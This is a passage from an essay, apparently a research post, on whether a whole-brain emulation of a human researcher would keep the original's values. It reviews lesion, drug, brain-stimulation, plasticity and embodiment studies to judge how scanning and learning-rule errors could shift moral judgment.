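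The difference came entirely from 13 hard cases, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people. In the other eight, which included abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, every vmPFC patient refused, as did nearly everyone else. The six patients had IQs from 84 to 143. Relatives and clinicians described a severe loss of empathy and guilt in five and a milder loss in the sixth. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the rules against harming people and in favour of saving them, but lacked the revulsion that usually settles a conflict between the two.

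Kahane and Shackel (2008) objected in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?* that many of the scenarios did not set the greater good against a duty. Five moral philosophers sorted the scenarios and judged that only 48 percent of the direct-harm scenarios did so. In a reply published with the critique, Koenigs and colleagues re-analysed their data using the philosophers' classification. They reported that the vmPFC patients chose the utilitarian option 71 percent of the time, against 51 percent for healthy people and 49 percent for the other patients. In nine scenarios that set duty against self-interest, the vmPFC patients approved the selfish act only 6 percent of the time, about as rarely as everyone else.

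The effect therefore held up, though a gap of 20 percentage points sounds less dramatic than the odds ratios, and six patients are too few to measure it precisely. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites nine other studies that found a similar shift in people with vmPFC damage, frontal head injuries or a dementia that affects the frontal lobes.

The meaning of the shift is less certain. A person who approves of killing one to save five may care more about the five or less about the rule against killing, and the usual dilemmas cannot separate the two, as *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* points out. The patients' lack of guilt makes the second explanation more likely. A review of lesion studies, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*,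 found that these patients tend to judge an act by its outcome and neglect the intention behind it. More time to think may not help, since *Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is associated with impairments* found abnormalities in both spontaneous and deliberate moral judgments.

Some other findings about the region have not held up as well. An early experiment found that vmPFC patients felt little regret after losing a gamble. A later one found normal regret in patients whose damage stayed within the vmPFC, and reduced regret in patients with damage to the cortex beside it. Schneider and Koenigs think the early result may have come from injuries that extended into that neighboring cortex. So neuroscientists are still unsure which patch of tissue does what, even in one of the most closely studied parts of the brain.

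Damage to the hippocampus, a structure best known for its role in memory, can push moral judgment the other way. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with this damage approved the utilitarian option less often than healthy people did, and that their skin responses showed more emotional arousal. An emulation project therefore could not assume that an error in a "memory" area would leave values unchanged.

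### How much a brain can lose

Koenigs and colleagues' study also contains evidence that values can survive some kinds of brain damage. Twelve patients had damage that spared the vmPFC, the amygdala and two other areas important for emotion, and their moral judgments were statistically indistinguishable from those of healthy people. Even the vmPFC patients kept their intelligence, their knowledge of social rules and their refusal to harm others for personal gain. Memories survive deep cooling that stops the brain's electrical activity, so values probably don't depend on unbroken activity either.

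The location of brain damage therefore seems to matter more than its presence. The comparison rests on a dozen people's answers to hypothetical questions, so it cannot show that every other region is irrelevant to character, or how much tissue a person could lose without it changing. But it is evidence against the idea that any disturbance of the brain will change a person's morals.

### Drugs that change the price of harm

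A drug reaches the whole brain at once, so it resembles a different kind of copying error. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), Crockett's group tested citalopram, an antidepressant that prolongs the action of the chemical messenger serotonin. According to NEJM Clinician, 24 healthy volunteers took citalopram, a comparison drug and a placebo at different times in a double-blind trial. On citalopram, people were more likely to condemn harming one person to save many, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. They were also less likely to reject unfair offers of money in a bargaining game where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. An emulated researcher with a similar shift might be gentler with colleagues and slower to reject a bad deal.

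The average effect came almost entirely from volunteers who scored high on empathy, as Siegel and Crockett note in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (2013). Those who scored low hardly changed.

Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, replaced the imaginary deaths with real money and mild electric shocks. Each volunteer made 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer. Sometimes the volunteer would receive the shocks and sometimes a stranger would, and at the end the experimenters carried out one choice at random. Leaving aside a correction for people's greater sensitivity to losses, the model that best describes the choices is

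value of accepting = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

The number κ (kappa) measures aversion to harm. Someone with a κ of 0 will accept any number of shocks for a profit, and someone with a κ near 1 will give up almost any sum to prevent one. The money and the harm balance when the offer per shock equals κ/(1 − κ), which is that person's price for a shock. Each volunteer has one κ for their own pain and another for the stranger's.

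Among 89 volunteers, those on a placebo wanted to be paid about 35 pence per shock to themselves and 44 pence per shock to the stranger. Those on a single dose of citalopram wanted 60 and 73 pence, around two-thirds more. Pain thresholds did not change, and mood changes did not explain the result. In a second group of 86, levodopa, which raises dopamine, removed people's greater reluctance to shock the stranger than themselves, and they gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the experiment. The levodopa result is weaker, because a direct comparison did not show that levodopa and citalopram differed in their effect on this extra reluctance.

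Later drug studies give a more mixed picture. In *Tryptophan-enriched diet or 5-hydroxytryptophan supplementation given in a randomized controlled trial*, a substance the body turns into serotonin made people judge bad behaviour more harshly in stories that ended well, but had no significant effect in three other kinds of story. *Acute lorazepam administration does not significantly affect moral attitudes or judgments* reports no significant effect from a common sedative. *Moral Judgment*, a review of moral judgment in multiple sclerosis, notes that even the direction of the change varied across studies of many drugs. Single doses can shift moral choices, but the shifts are mostly moderate, and a drug's effect on one person poorly predicts its effect on another.

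### Gambling on dopamine drugs

Parkinson's disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients on these drugs start to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively. *Data from: Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol, 2019) describes 411 patients whom doctors interviewed every year for up to five years. Among those without such disorders at the start, an estimated 52 percent of patients who had ever taken an agonist developed one within five years, compared with 12 percent of those who never had. Higher doses and longer treatment each raised the risk, and the disorders gradually resolved when patients stopped the drug.

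Other studies give lower figures, partly because they count current cases. A survey of 3,090 patients, covered in MDedge's *Parkinson's Tx May Raise Risk of Impulse Control*, found a current disorder in 17 percent of patients on agonists and 7 percent of the rest. Compulsive gambling affected 3.5 percent of patients on agonists and 1.6 percent of the others, while compulsive buying affected 7.2 and 2.9 percent. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found corresponding overall rates of 15.4 and 6.9 percent among 470 patients in Luxembourg. Rates also depend on how a disorder is defined. Baig, Kelly and colleagues, in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease and RBD*, found that over a fifth of patients screened positive on a questionnaire. Of the positive patients they interviewed, only 10 percent met the formal criteria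 for a disorder, and another 33 percent had milder symptoms.

The evidence still supports a link to the drugs, but not the original estimate of its size. Much also depends on the patient. In the large survey, risk was higher for people who were unmarried or had a family history of gambling problems, and Baig and colleagues found that mood and support networks affected how severe the problem became. Values include what a person would act to bring about, and a compulsive gambler's actions now serve something other than his family, even if he still loves them and is ashamed of what he does. He may not report this change, because patients tend to deny or minimise these disorders, as a neurologist told MDedge.

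### The dispute over deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses to a small target in the brain, most often to relieve the movement symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, mentions patients who became hypersexual and others who became apathetic. Researchers disagree about how often such changes happen. Critics who reviewed more than 1,500 articles found very few first-hand studies behind the many claims that stimulation changes personality, and called the debate a speculative bubble. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agreed that the debate was inflated but argued against dismissing it. They replied that the trials the critics wanted might be unable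 to show whether stimulation directly causes such changes.

The existing studies conflict. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, 12 of 17 patients with electrodes recalled becoming less extraverted and 11 recalled becoming less conscientious, while 14 of their relatives reported more neuroticism. But 10 of 15 patients who had received a drug through a pump also reported becoming less conscientious, so the illness, or the way people remember their healthier selves, may explain part of the change. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, 49 patients named the characteristics they most feared losing. Over time, both the patients and their care partners rated those characteristics as stronger.

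Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, list the lack of randomised trials among the main weaknesses of research on this question. Some patients probably change in ways that matter, but nobody knows how many. If doctors cannot settle this for patients they can interview before and after surgery, the makers of an emulation should not expect to settle it easily for a copy.

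### Scattered errors and shared errors

The harmful cases all disturb many cells in the same way at once, either by removing a whole region or by changing how one chemical acts throughout the brain. Scattered errors should do less harm because they tend to cancel. Suppose a model neuron has 10,000 synapses of equal strength, and the scan's estimate of each is off by 10 percent, too high or too low at random. The neuron's total input is then off by about 0.1 percent (10 percent divided by the square root of 10,000). If the scan instead makes every synapse 10 percent too strong, the errors don't cancel and the total is off by 10 percent.

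Real neurons do not simply add up their inputs, and averaging would do little to protect a memory that depends on a few synapses. The arithmetic of averaging still matters for emulation, because modellers will write one rule for each type of cell or receptor and apply it millions of times. If they get the rule for one type of serotonin receptor wrong, every receptor of that type will be wrong in the same direction, as if the emulated researcher had taken a drug that never wears off. Scanning errors are more likely to resemble an injury, for example if a block of tissue deteriorates before it is scanned.

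A local loss is probably worse than a moderate chemical shift. EVR's life fell apart, whereas citalopram changed how much money people would give up to reduce pain, and most patients on dopamine agonists in the large survey had no current disorder. A chemical error should also be easier to repair, since engineers could correct a single rule, while the memories and learned attachments stored in a missing region would be lost too. But engineers would first have to notice the error, and their only evidence of how the emulation used to feel might be its own report.

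### Is a mind as hard to specify as its values?

The essay that called human minds fragile used cases like these to argue against Christiano's plan to define an AI's goal through a modelled person. The plan assumes that describing a human-like mind is easier than teaching an AI good values directly. Researchers already accept that values are fragile, meaning that a description of them with one piece missing may lead to terrible results. If small physical changes also transform a person's moral intuitions, the essay argued, then a description of the person's brain may be at least as fragile, in which case the plan has no advantage over teaching the AI values directly.

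The evidence from injuries and drugs only partly supports this. The essay claimed that a little magnetic interference with the amygdala would make someone want to be a serial killer, but it gave no evidence, and commenters challenged the claim. One pointed out that magnetic stimulation can make a finger twitch or briefly stop a person speaking, and that doctors still can't predict well how a brain injury will affect a particular patient. The essay also noted that many prisoners have damage to the frontal lobes or amygdala, but this doesn't show that most people with such damage become criminals. The vmPFC patients, its best example, still refused every act that nearly everyone else refused.

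Christiano replied that this sensitivity helps the modeller, because a modest amount of data will then expose a wrong model. He thinks how the brain is physically built hardly matters. Flipping random bits in a computer makes it malfunction, but that matters little for predictions about the computer unless someone expects its bits to flip.

This is a good answer for a model inferred from a person's behaviour, as in Christiano's proposal. It works less well for an emulation built from a scan, because copying errors are flipped bits. His point about detection still applies, and the figures from Koenigs and colleagues allow a rough test. Suppose the original would choose the utilitarian option in half of a set of hard dilemmas and the faulty copy would choose it in 71 percent. If the answers are independent, the test would need only a modest amount of data, as he predicted: about 33 dilemmas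 would give an 80 percent chance of catching the fault with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

But the testers would have to know which dilemmas to ask about. The vmPFC patients answered 37 of the 50 scenarios much as other people did, so testers who asked only those kinds of questions would have found no difference, however many they asked.

Christiano also suggested that a model of a person need not capture their values in full if the AI only has to do what people want and can ask them when needed. Errors in the model do matter less when the AI can ask living people. But an emulated researcher working at high speed is supposed to supply the answers itself, so errors in the emulation still matter.

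### A cortex without the rest

One writer has warned brain emulation researchers that a project might produce a working cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, without the deeper systems that drive feeling and motivation. The cortex may be the easiest part to get working because it is relatively uniform. It is also easier to test, since checking whether an emulation solves problems is much easier than checking whether it gets angry at the right times. The usual argument for trusting an emulation is that it contains whatever produces love, care and wisdom in people, and this argument no longer applies if the project has left those parts out.

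Current research is heading somewhat in this direction. The detailed wiring maps from mice and humans cover small blocks of cortex, and Eon's simulated fly largely lacks hunger and hormones. Evidence from patients also makes the warning plausible. The vmPFC is part of the cortex, but according to Koenigs and colleagues it sends signals to deeper regions that produce the bodily side of emotion. The serotonin and dopamine that changed people's choices come mainly from small groups of cells beneath the cortex. But no patient has lost all of these systems and kept a working cortex, so nobody knows whether a copy without them would think without caring or barely think at all.

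EVR's case suggests something in between. A copy with his deficits could solve a problem that someone else had set. It might do badly at choosing which problem deserves a year of work, or at dropping an idea that had stopped producing results, because vmPFC patients are slow to change course when a choice that used to bring rewards no longer does. It would still know the rules, and could give the original's answer word for word if asked whether researchers should report a result that embarrasses their laboratory. The fault would appear only when honesty conflicted with something else it had learned to value.

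### What an error budget would have to count

Engineers use an error budget to set how much total error a device can have and to divide it among the parts. For an emulated researcher, the percentage of synapses scanned correctly would be a poor measure of error. A copy with 99 percent of its synapses correct could work well if the errors were scattered at random, but might resemble EVR if they were all in the vmPFC. The budget should set the tightest limits on errors that repeat across many cells, and on errors in the regions and chemicals that studies of patients and volunteers have already shown to matter. Those limits would affect the choice of scanning method, since serotonin and dopamine concentrations enter Sandberg and Bostrom's scheme only at level 6.

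Nobody can yet put numbers on the limits of acceptable error. The citalopram experiment shows how one dose changes the price people put on a shock, but no study has worked out what error in a simulated receptor would be equivalent to a given dose. The same error may also matter more in some people than in others, as citalopram had a larger effect in people with high empathy, so a limit that is safe for emulating one person may be too loose for another.

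Tests of intelligence would miss many of the worst faults. EVR passed them, and so did most of the six patients in the moral judgment study. Tests of moral knowledge would do little better, because the patients knew the rules. A project would learn more by giving the copy the kinds of tasks that exposed these faults in people, provided it had recorded how the original chose before the scan. These tasks include picking cards from gambling decks, stating preferences repeatedly, and making real trade-offs between profit and someone else's pain. A copy that passed on its first day could still have the dopamine fault. Patients who took agonists for longer were more likely to develop a disorder, and some had been on the drug for years before they began to gamble.

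## Would an emulation stay like its original as it learns?

An emulated researcher who matches her original on the first day will still change as she learns, and her values or judgment may drift if the emulation's learning rules are wrong. Modellers therefore need to know both the brain's state at the time of the scan and how experience changes it, and they know much less about how experience changes it.

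### Plasticity from milliseconds to years

The briefest changes to synapses last from milliseconds to minutes. When a neuron fires several times in a row, calcium builds up in its terminals and makes each new impulse more likely to release neurotransmitter. If the firing continues, the terminals can run short of neurotransmitter ready for release, and the synapses weaken. *Synaptic plasticity in schizophrenia pathophysiology* links these changes to short-term memory. *From Sensation to Action* describes a proposal that people hold things in mind partly through such changes, which preserve a trace of one burst of activity until the next.

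Heavier stimulation has longer effects. In experiments, stimulating a synapse at about 100 pulses a second strengthens it for hours or more, an effect called long-term potentiation, while about five pulses a second can weaken it. To make such a change last, the cell has to switch on genes and build proteins. Hormones, stress and lack of sleep affect that process.

Over days and weeks, neurons also grow new spines and lose old ones. *Dendritic Spine Plasticity* reports that in several areas of cortex in juvenile mice, 13 to 20 percent of spines vanish within two weeks, while new ones amount to 5 to 8 percent. Turnover is slower in adults. *Long-term changes of spine dynamics and microglia after transient peripheral immune response* reports that fewer than 5 percent of spines in one area of adult mouse cortex changed in a week, and fewer than 10 percent in eight weeks, but that a brief immune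 reaction outside the brain altered this turnover long afterwards. Spines change faster in some other regions. *Chronic 2P-STED imaging reveals high turnover of dendritic spines in the hippocampus* describes rapid change over four days in mice, and *Stability and dynamics of dendritic spines in macaque prefrontal cortex* reports that spines appeared and disappeared within four hours.

The rate of spine turnover seems to matter for learning. In *Hotspots of dendritic spine turnover facilitate clustered spine addition and learning*, mice whose spines turned over faster before training learned better. An emulation with the wrong turnover rate might therefore learn at a different speed from its original, even if every connection was correct at the start.

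### Why one scan cannot show the rules

Destructive scanning records each synapse only once, so the scan alone cannot show the rules by which synapses change during learning. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists several properties that wiring maps leave unknown, and ranks plasticity and learning rules as perhaps the most important. With current technology, experimenters would have to measure such properties separately for each of thousands of cell types.

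Zanichelli and colleagues offer a scale for how long a period of learning a brain model reproduces, from none through seconds and days to years. The research plans need emulations that reproduce years of learning. Their report covers plasticity only briefly and does not discuss whether an emulation would keep its original's personality.

Repeated measurements would help identify a brain's learning rule. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020), researchers trained many artificial neural networks under different learning rules and recorded summary statistics as the networks learned. These statistics were enough to tell the classes of rule apart. Activity from a few hundred units, measured at intervals during learning, seemed a good basis for telling them apart in animals too. But sorting networks into a few known classes is much easier than discovering an unknown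 rule.

*Indistinguishable network dynamics can emerge from unalike plasticity rules* shows how much harder discovery could be. The researchers started with a textbook formula called Oja's rule:

change in strength = η × y × (x − y × w)

Here x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron, w is the current strength of the connection, and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The connection strengthens when both neurons are active, and the subtracted term stops it from growing without limit.

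The researchers simulated a tiny network that followed Oja's rule. They then trained a flexible rule to produce activity that a second program could not tell from the first network's. The training succeeded, but the two rules changed the connections quite differently. Oja's rule made them settle on the main pattern in the input, which the new rule never did. The researchers guess that complex rules in larger networks would be harder to identify, but allow that they might be easier. If brains are similar, a model could match every recording of a person's neural activity and still store something different from what the person stored.

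The most direct way to find the rules by which neurons change during learning is to grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them in a known way, then preserve them at a chosen moment and see what has changed. By one rough estimate, a million such measurements would cost $100 million, and a hundred million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements the modellers would need, or whether neurons in a dish change as they would in a person at work.

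### Working without new memories

A project could avoid the problem by leaving plasticity out. The emulation would keep what the original knew at the time of the scan, and experience could not alter its connections, so learning could not corrupt its values. It might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. That would depend largely on whether the engineers kept the quickest synaptic changes, because without them it might be unable to follow a long sentence.

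Dalrymple compared such an upload to the patient H.M., whose case suggests what this would be like. In 1953 a surgeon treated his epilepsy by removing tissue from the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. H.M. remained intelligent and remembered much of his earlier life. He once kept a three-digit number in mind for 15 minutes by constantly rehearsing it, but soon after he stopped, he had forgotten both the number and the effort to remember it. He could still learn skills through practice. Over three days he became good at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though he did not remember having tried before.

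A frozen emulation would be able to learn even less than H.M. could. He lost one system for storing memories but kept plasticity in the rest of his brain, whereas the emulation would lose all lasting plasticity and so could not get better at tracing the star, as he did. In another way the emulation would be better off. H.M. lost brain tissue, and damage to the hippocampus may itself affect moral judgment, but the emulation would still have its hippocampus and whatever the original had stored there.

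Such a worker could do some research in short sessions, such as checking one step of a proof or judging which of two experiments looked sounder. For anything longer she would depend on notes. If she lost the thread after ten minutes and read 200 words a minute, reading 1,600 words of notes would take eight minutes and leave her two to think. The project could save her state just after she had read the notes and start many copies from that point. That would avoid repeating the reading, but each copy would still have only two minutes to think.

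If an emulated researcher had too little time to work, her judgment might fail before her inventiveness did. One critic of emulation research argues that people limited to thirty seconds could not tell good work from bad, so they would have to let some very bad ideas through or reject nearly everything. The critic is sceptical even of half-hour workers, finds five or ten hours more plausible, and thinks a month would probably be enough. These are guesses, but they suggest that splitting up research works only if the pieces are fairly large, and a worker who spends a month on a problem has to learn.

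Engineers may not be able to add plasticity to an emulation one rule at a time. In *Memory by a thousand rules*, Confavreux, Harrington and colleagues (2025) used a computer search to find sets of four plasticity rules, one for each type of connection between excitatory and inhibitory neurons, that kept a simulated network stable. The search found thousands of sets, but most of the rules were unstable on their own. An emulation with one correct rule and the other three missing could therefore behave worse than one with no plasticity.

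### If the rules are slightly wrong

One sceptical analysis from 2026 compares running an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules to taking a drug for years. The emulation would still be coherent and recognisably the same person, but she would learn and handle her emotions differently, and gradually develop a different personality. It argues that the brain's fast electrical processing seems robust, because people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The slower machinery seems more delicate, because antidepressants, sedatives and lost sleep alter mood or memory even though they leave the wiring in place.

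This is plausible, but the drug evidence does not isolate the effect of the learning rules. Citalopram changed people's choices after a single dose, which left little time for learning. The dopamine drugs are a better match because their effects can take years to appear. A wrong rule could be worse than a drug in one respect, because correcting it would prevent new errors but leave the connections the emulation had formed under the old rule. Engineers might not be able to tell which of the emulation's new convictions came from the fault.

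Modellers who do not know the brain's learning rules may be tempted to give the emulation an adjustable rule and use machine learning to tune it until the whole system performs well. Another critic argues that this would undermine the main reason for trusting an emulation. On this view, the result might be just like a person for about thirty seconds, because its wiring came from one. It would then learn by rules that did the same job as human ones in a different way, and it would slowly become more alien.

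The critic's reason is that usefulness is much easier to score than humanness. Many learning rules might let an emulated researcher master a new branch of mathematics, but far fewer would also leave her as unwilling to mislead a colleague as she was before. A training process that scored only the mathematics would not favor the rules that preserved this unwillingness.

The best reply is that modellers can train the missing parts on biological data. Zanichelli and colleagues already want to learn from small animals how structure determines function. Researchers could do something similar for plasticity by training a model on how real synapses change and testing it on cells it has not seen. They would score the model on how well it matched real neurons, whether or not that made the emulation more productive.

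Brains may also tolerate some variation in their learning rules. People differ in their genes, hormones and age, so they presumably learn by slightly different rules, yet they do not become alien to one another. In Confavreux and colleagues' simulations, thousands of different rule sets kept a network stable, and simple kinds of memory, such as detecting something new, came almost automatically. But the search selected rule sets for stability, and a stable network can still have the wrong values.

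The reply answers the critic only for timescales that experimenters can measure. They can watch a synapse in a dish for hours or days, but they cannot follow all the synapses of a thinking person for a year. A model trained on the short experiments would have to extrapolate to the longer periods over which drift would show.

### How far small errors could carry a person

Small errors matter mainly if they add up. We can measure a trait such as caution in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ. About two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. Suppose, for illustration, that faulty learning shifts an emulation's caution by 0.01 standard deviations a day for 1,000 days.

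If each day's error is equally likely to go up or down, most of the errors cancel. The typical total is 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32. If every error goes the same way, the total is 10, far outside the human range. Now suppose that something also pulls the trait back each day by 2 percent of its distance from the starting point. The trait then moves only until the pull equals the push:

0.02 × distance = 0.01, so distance = 0.5

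The trait gets halfway to this limit in about five weeks and never passes it. The table shows the shift after 1,000 days in each case.

| Daily error of 0.01 | No pull | Pull of 2% a day |
|---|---|---|
| In a random direction | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Always in the same direction | 10 | 0.5 |

A shift of 0.5 standard deviations would make a person of average caution more cautious than about 69 percent of people. Her friends might notice, but she would still be an ordinary person. With a weaker pull of 0.2 percent a day, the limit is 5, and the trait would reach 4.3 by day 1,000. Errors in learning rules are also likely to fall in the bottom row, because every brain cell of a given type would share them.

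### What could pull an emulation back

Some of the pull could come from the brain itself. The subtracted part of Oja's rule works this way. With a single steady input, the strength of the connection settles at 1. If modellers made the subtracted part 10 percent too weak, the strength would settle at about 1.05. If they left it out, the strength would grow without limit.

Real neurons have comparable controls. *A subpopulation of cortical VIP-expressing interneurons with highly dynamic spines* followed 16 branches of neurons in mice for up to 54 days. New spines made up for lost ones, so the average density stayed constant. But keeping the number of spines constant does not restore the lost ones. Controls like these might stop a network from falling silent or becoming overactive and still let the person's opinions drift freely.

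Old habits and other people probably do more to keep a person's values stable. Most dendritic spines in the adult mouse cortex last for weeks, so anything new has to compete with a lot of earlier learning. Colleagues object when a researcher starts cutting corners, and her family notices when she becomes harsh. An emulation could benefit from both if the scan preserved the old learning and the emulation spent time with people who had known the original.

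Other copies of an emulated researcher would be bad at correcting her drift. If they all had the same faulty rule, they would drift in the same direction and seem normal to one another. She couldn't rely on her own conscience either, because it might have drifted too. But engineers could counter the drift by resetting her to an earlier state.

### How much people's values change anyway

We shouldn't require that an emulation never change, because the original would have changed too. Psychologists study how people's values change by giving them the same questionnaire years apart, on how much they care about things like security, achievement, tradition and the welfare of others. Adults are fairly consistent. Over several years, the correlation between earlier and later scores is often between 0.5 and 0.8, and group averages move slowly. Young people tend to change more than the middle-aged.

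These correlations allow a rough comparison with the drift example. If the spread of scores stays the same, a correlation of r means that a typical person moves by √(2 × (1 − r)) standard deviations. For a correlation of 0.7, that is 0.77. Part of this is noise, since people answer a little differently even after two weeks. If the correlation over two weeks were 0.8, the true correlation over the years would be about 0.7 ÷ 0.8 = 0.875, and the real shift would be about 0.5 standard deviations.

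An emulation allowed to shift by up to 0.5 could therefore change about as much as an ordinary person might in several years. But this error would add to the normal changes, and every copy with the same fault would shift in the same direction, whereas ordinary people change in different directions. The questionnaires also only record what people say they value. The patients with damage behind the forehead still knew the moral rules, so an emulation could likewise give the same answers as its original but act differently when honesty put it at a disadvantage.

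Studies of major life changes suggest that migration tends to change people's values more than professional training does, apparently because migration changes so much of a person's life at once. People who enter a profession often already have values that suit it, so training may change those values little. An emulated researcher would lose her body, her home and her place in her family on the same day, a greater upheaval than anyone in these studies went through.

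## Does an emulated mind need a body?

The body may be the easiest to replace of all the things an emulated researcher would lose when she is scanned. A computer that can run a brain can also simulate a body and a room. Engineers would still have to choose which of the body's signals to include and how accurately to simulate them, and nobody knows how much of a person's character depends on those signals.

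### What a body supplies

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an "adequate" body and environment, which give the emulation enough input to act and be tested, from "convincing" ones, which feel nearly or wholly real. They thought 2008 video-game technology was already good enough for an adequate world. A person might adapt to it but would probably find it confining, so they suggest a convincing world if long-term mental well-being matters. Most of the table comes from their account.

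| What the body supplies | What engineers would simulate | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | light reaching the retina | 500 to 1,000 trillion FLOPS for complete realistic pictures, less if only the centre of the view is sharp |
| Hearing | vibrations in the air | up to 16 trillion FLOPS for a space two metres across, with large savings from shortcuts |
| Smell and taste | molecules carried by air or touching the tongue | coarse for smell, though people have about 350 types of smell receptor; finer for the texture of food |
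| Touch | forces and vibrations on the skin | about a thousand updates a second |
| Posture and balance | stretch in muscles and tendons, fluid in the inner ear | a working model of the muscles; balance costs almost nothing |
| Interoception | heartbeat, breath, blood oxygen, hunger | simple models may be enough |
| Hormones | the amounts that reach the brain | simple models for hunger and eating, unknown for mood |
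| Sleep and fatigue | a daily cycle of light, and chemical changes that build up during waking | unknown; much of it belongs to the brain model |

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOPS, and a detailed body with some 600 muscles would take about a hundred trillion more. Together they would take less than a ten-thousandth of the 10¹⁹ FLOPS needed for the brain.

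Knowing what to simulate is harder, especially inside the body. Sensors in the organs send signals through the spinal cord and the vagus nerve to the brainstem, and from there to the insula and the anterior cingulate, two areas of cortex that help keep the body stable. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes how the brain uses such signals to infer the body's condition and prepare for needs before they arise. Engineers couldn't safely omit a signal, because the brain might interpret its absence as an emergency. Similarly, if the simulated blood held too much carbon dioxide, the emulated researcher might feel she was suffocating.

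Hormones are a larger gap. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* lists them among the parts any viable emulation must include, but Zanichelli and colleagues say current models mostly omit the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. Researchers have good sensors for only 12 to 15 of the hundreds of these chemicals.

Sleep depends less on the body, since the brain itself produces much of the cycle. An accurate emulation of a researcher would probably get tired even without muscles. Engineers might want to remove her fatigue, but that would alter chemistry that also affects how she learns. If she ran at five times human speed, her simulated sun would have to rise every 4.8 hours of real time to match her sleep cycle.

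The neuroscientist Rahnev (2025), in *Uploading the human mind to a computer*, warns that even minor distortions in the simulated senses could seriously harm an upload's mental health. Rahnev's evidence is that sensory deprivation is a form of torture and that people who have trouble sensing hunger, pain or thirst often have mental health problems. But these are large disturbances, and the link to mental health problems is only a correlation. Sandberg and Bostrom note that people accept a 20 percent change in an object's length when they aren't paying attention to it, and 3 percent when they are. People seem to tolerate visual distortions, at least, better than Rahnev fears, but there is no comparable figure for a slightly wrong heartbeat.

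### Do gut feelings guide choice?

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that people need bodily feelings to make good decisions. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) explains the idea and reviews the evidence. In this account, when someone considers an option, their heart, gut and muscles react as they did to similar options in the past. The brain uses this reaction, the "somatic marker", as a rough sign of whether the option is good or bad. This rules out bad options early, so the person reasons carefully only about the rest.

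In Damasio's account, the brain can either sense the body's reaction (the "body loop") or predict it and use the prediction without waiting for the body (the "as-if loop"). An emulated researcher without a body would lose the body loop but might keep the as-if loop, because the scan would have copied the circuits that make the prediction.

The main evidence comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game that EVR and other patients with vmPFC damage play badly. Each card from the two bad decks pays $100, and each card from the two good decks pays $50. But penalties over ten cards total $1,250 in a bad deck and $250 in a good one, so a player loses $250 on ten cards from a bad deck and gains $250 on ten from a good one. Players draw 100 cards without knowing these payoffs and penalties.

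Damasio's laboratory compared six patients with 44 healthy people in its first experiment, and seven patients with 12 healthy people in its second. The seven patients did not sweat before risky choices, but they did sweat after wins and losses. The laboratory then interrupted ten healthy players and six patients every ten cards to ask what they understood. The healthy players started to sweat before bad choices, and to avoid them, before they could explain the game. About 30 percent of the healthy players never worked it out but did well anyway, while half the patients worked it out and still chose badly. Feelings appeared to guide people's choices before they understood the game, and understanding it without those feelings did not appear to be enough to choose well.

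Later experiments weakened both conclusions. Maia and McClelland asked 20 healthy players more detailed questions and found that those who chose well could nearly always say roughly which decks were better. The sweating might therefore result from what players know. Tomb's group rearranged the game so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. People still preferred the good decks but now sweated more before choosing them, which suggests that sweat reflects the size of the stakes. In an experiment with 96 students, only the best-performing third sweated differently before good and bad choices, though the middle third also learned the game. One patient with frontal damage played badly despite seemingly normal emotional reactions.

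Damasio's group answered that a marker can signal a good option as well as a bad one, and that it need not be unconscious. A later review of the task, *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, also points out that the hypothesis always left room for reasoning, since it holds that emotion comes first and helps explicit knowledge develop. This defence is reasonable, but Dunn and colleagues argue that it makes the hypothesis hard to distinguish from other explanations of how people choose. The game is still useful for finding people who decide badly, but it is poor evidence that their bodies are the reason.

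### People who lose signals from the body

A more direct test is to study people whose brains receive fewer signals from their bodies. North and O'Carroll (2001), in *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, gave the gambling task to people paralysed by a complete injury at the sixth vertebra of the neck, which blocks most feedback through the spinal cord. Neither their choices nor their winnings differed significantly from those of matched healthy people. Spinal injuries may affect emotion more than decisions. Dunn and colleagues cite three studies in which people with such injuries felt emotions less intensely, and a more recent one that did not support this.

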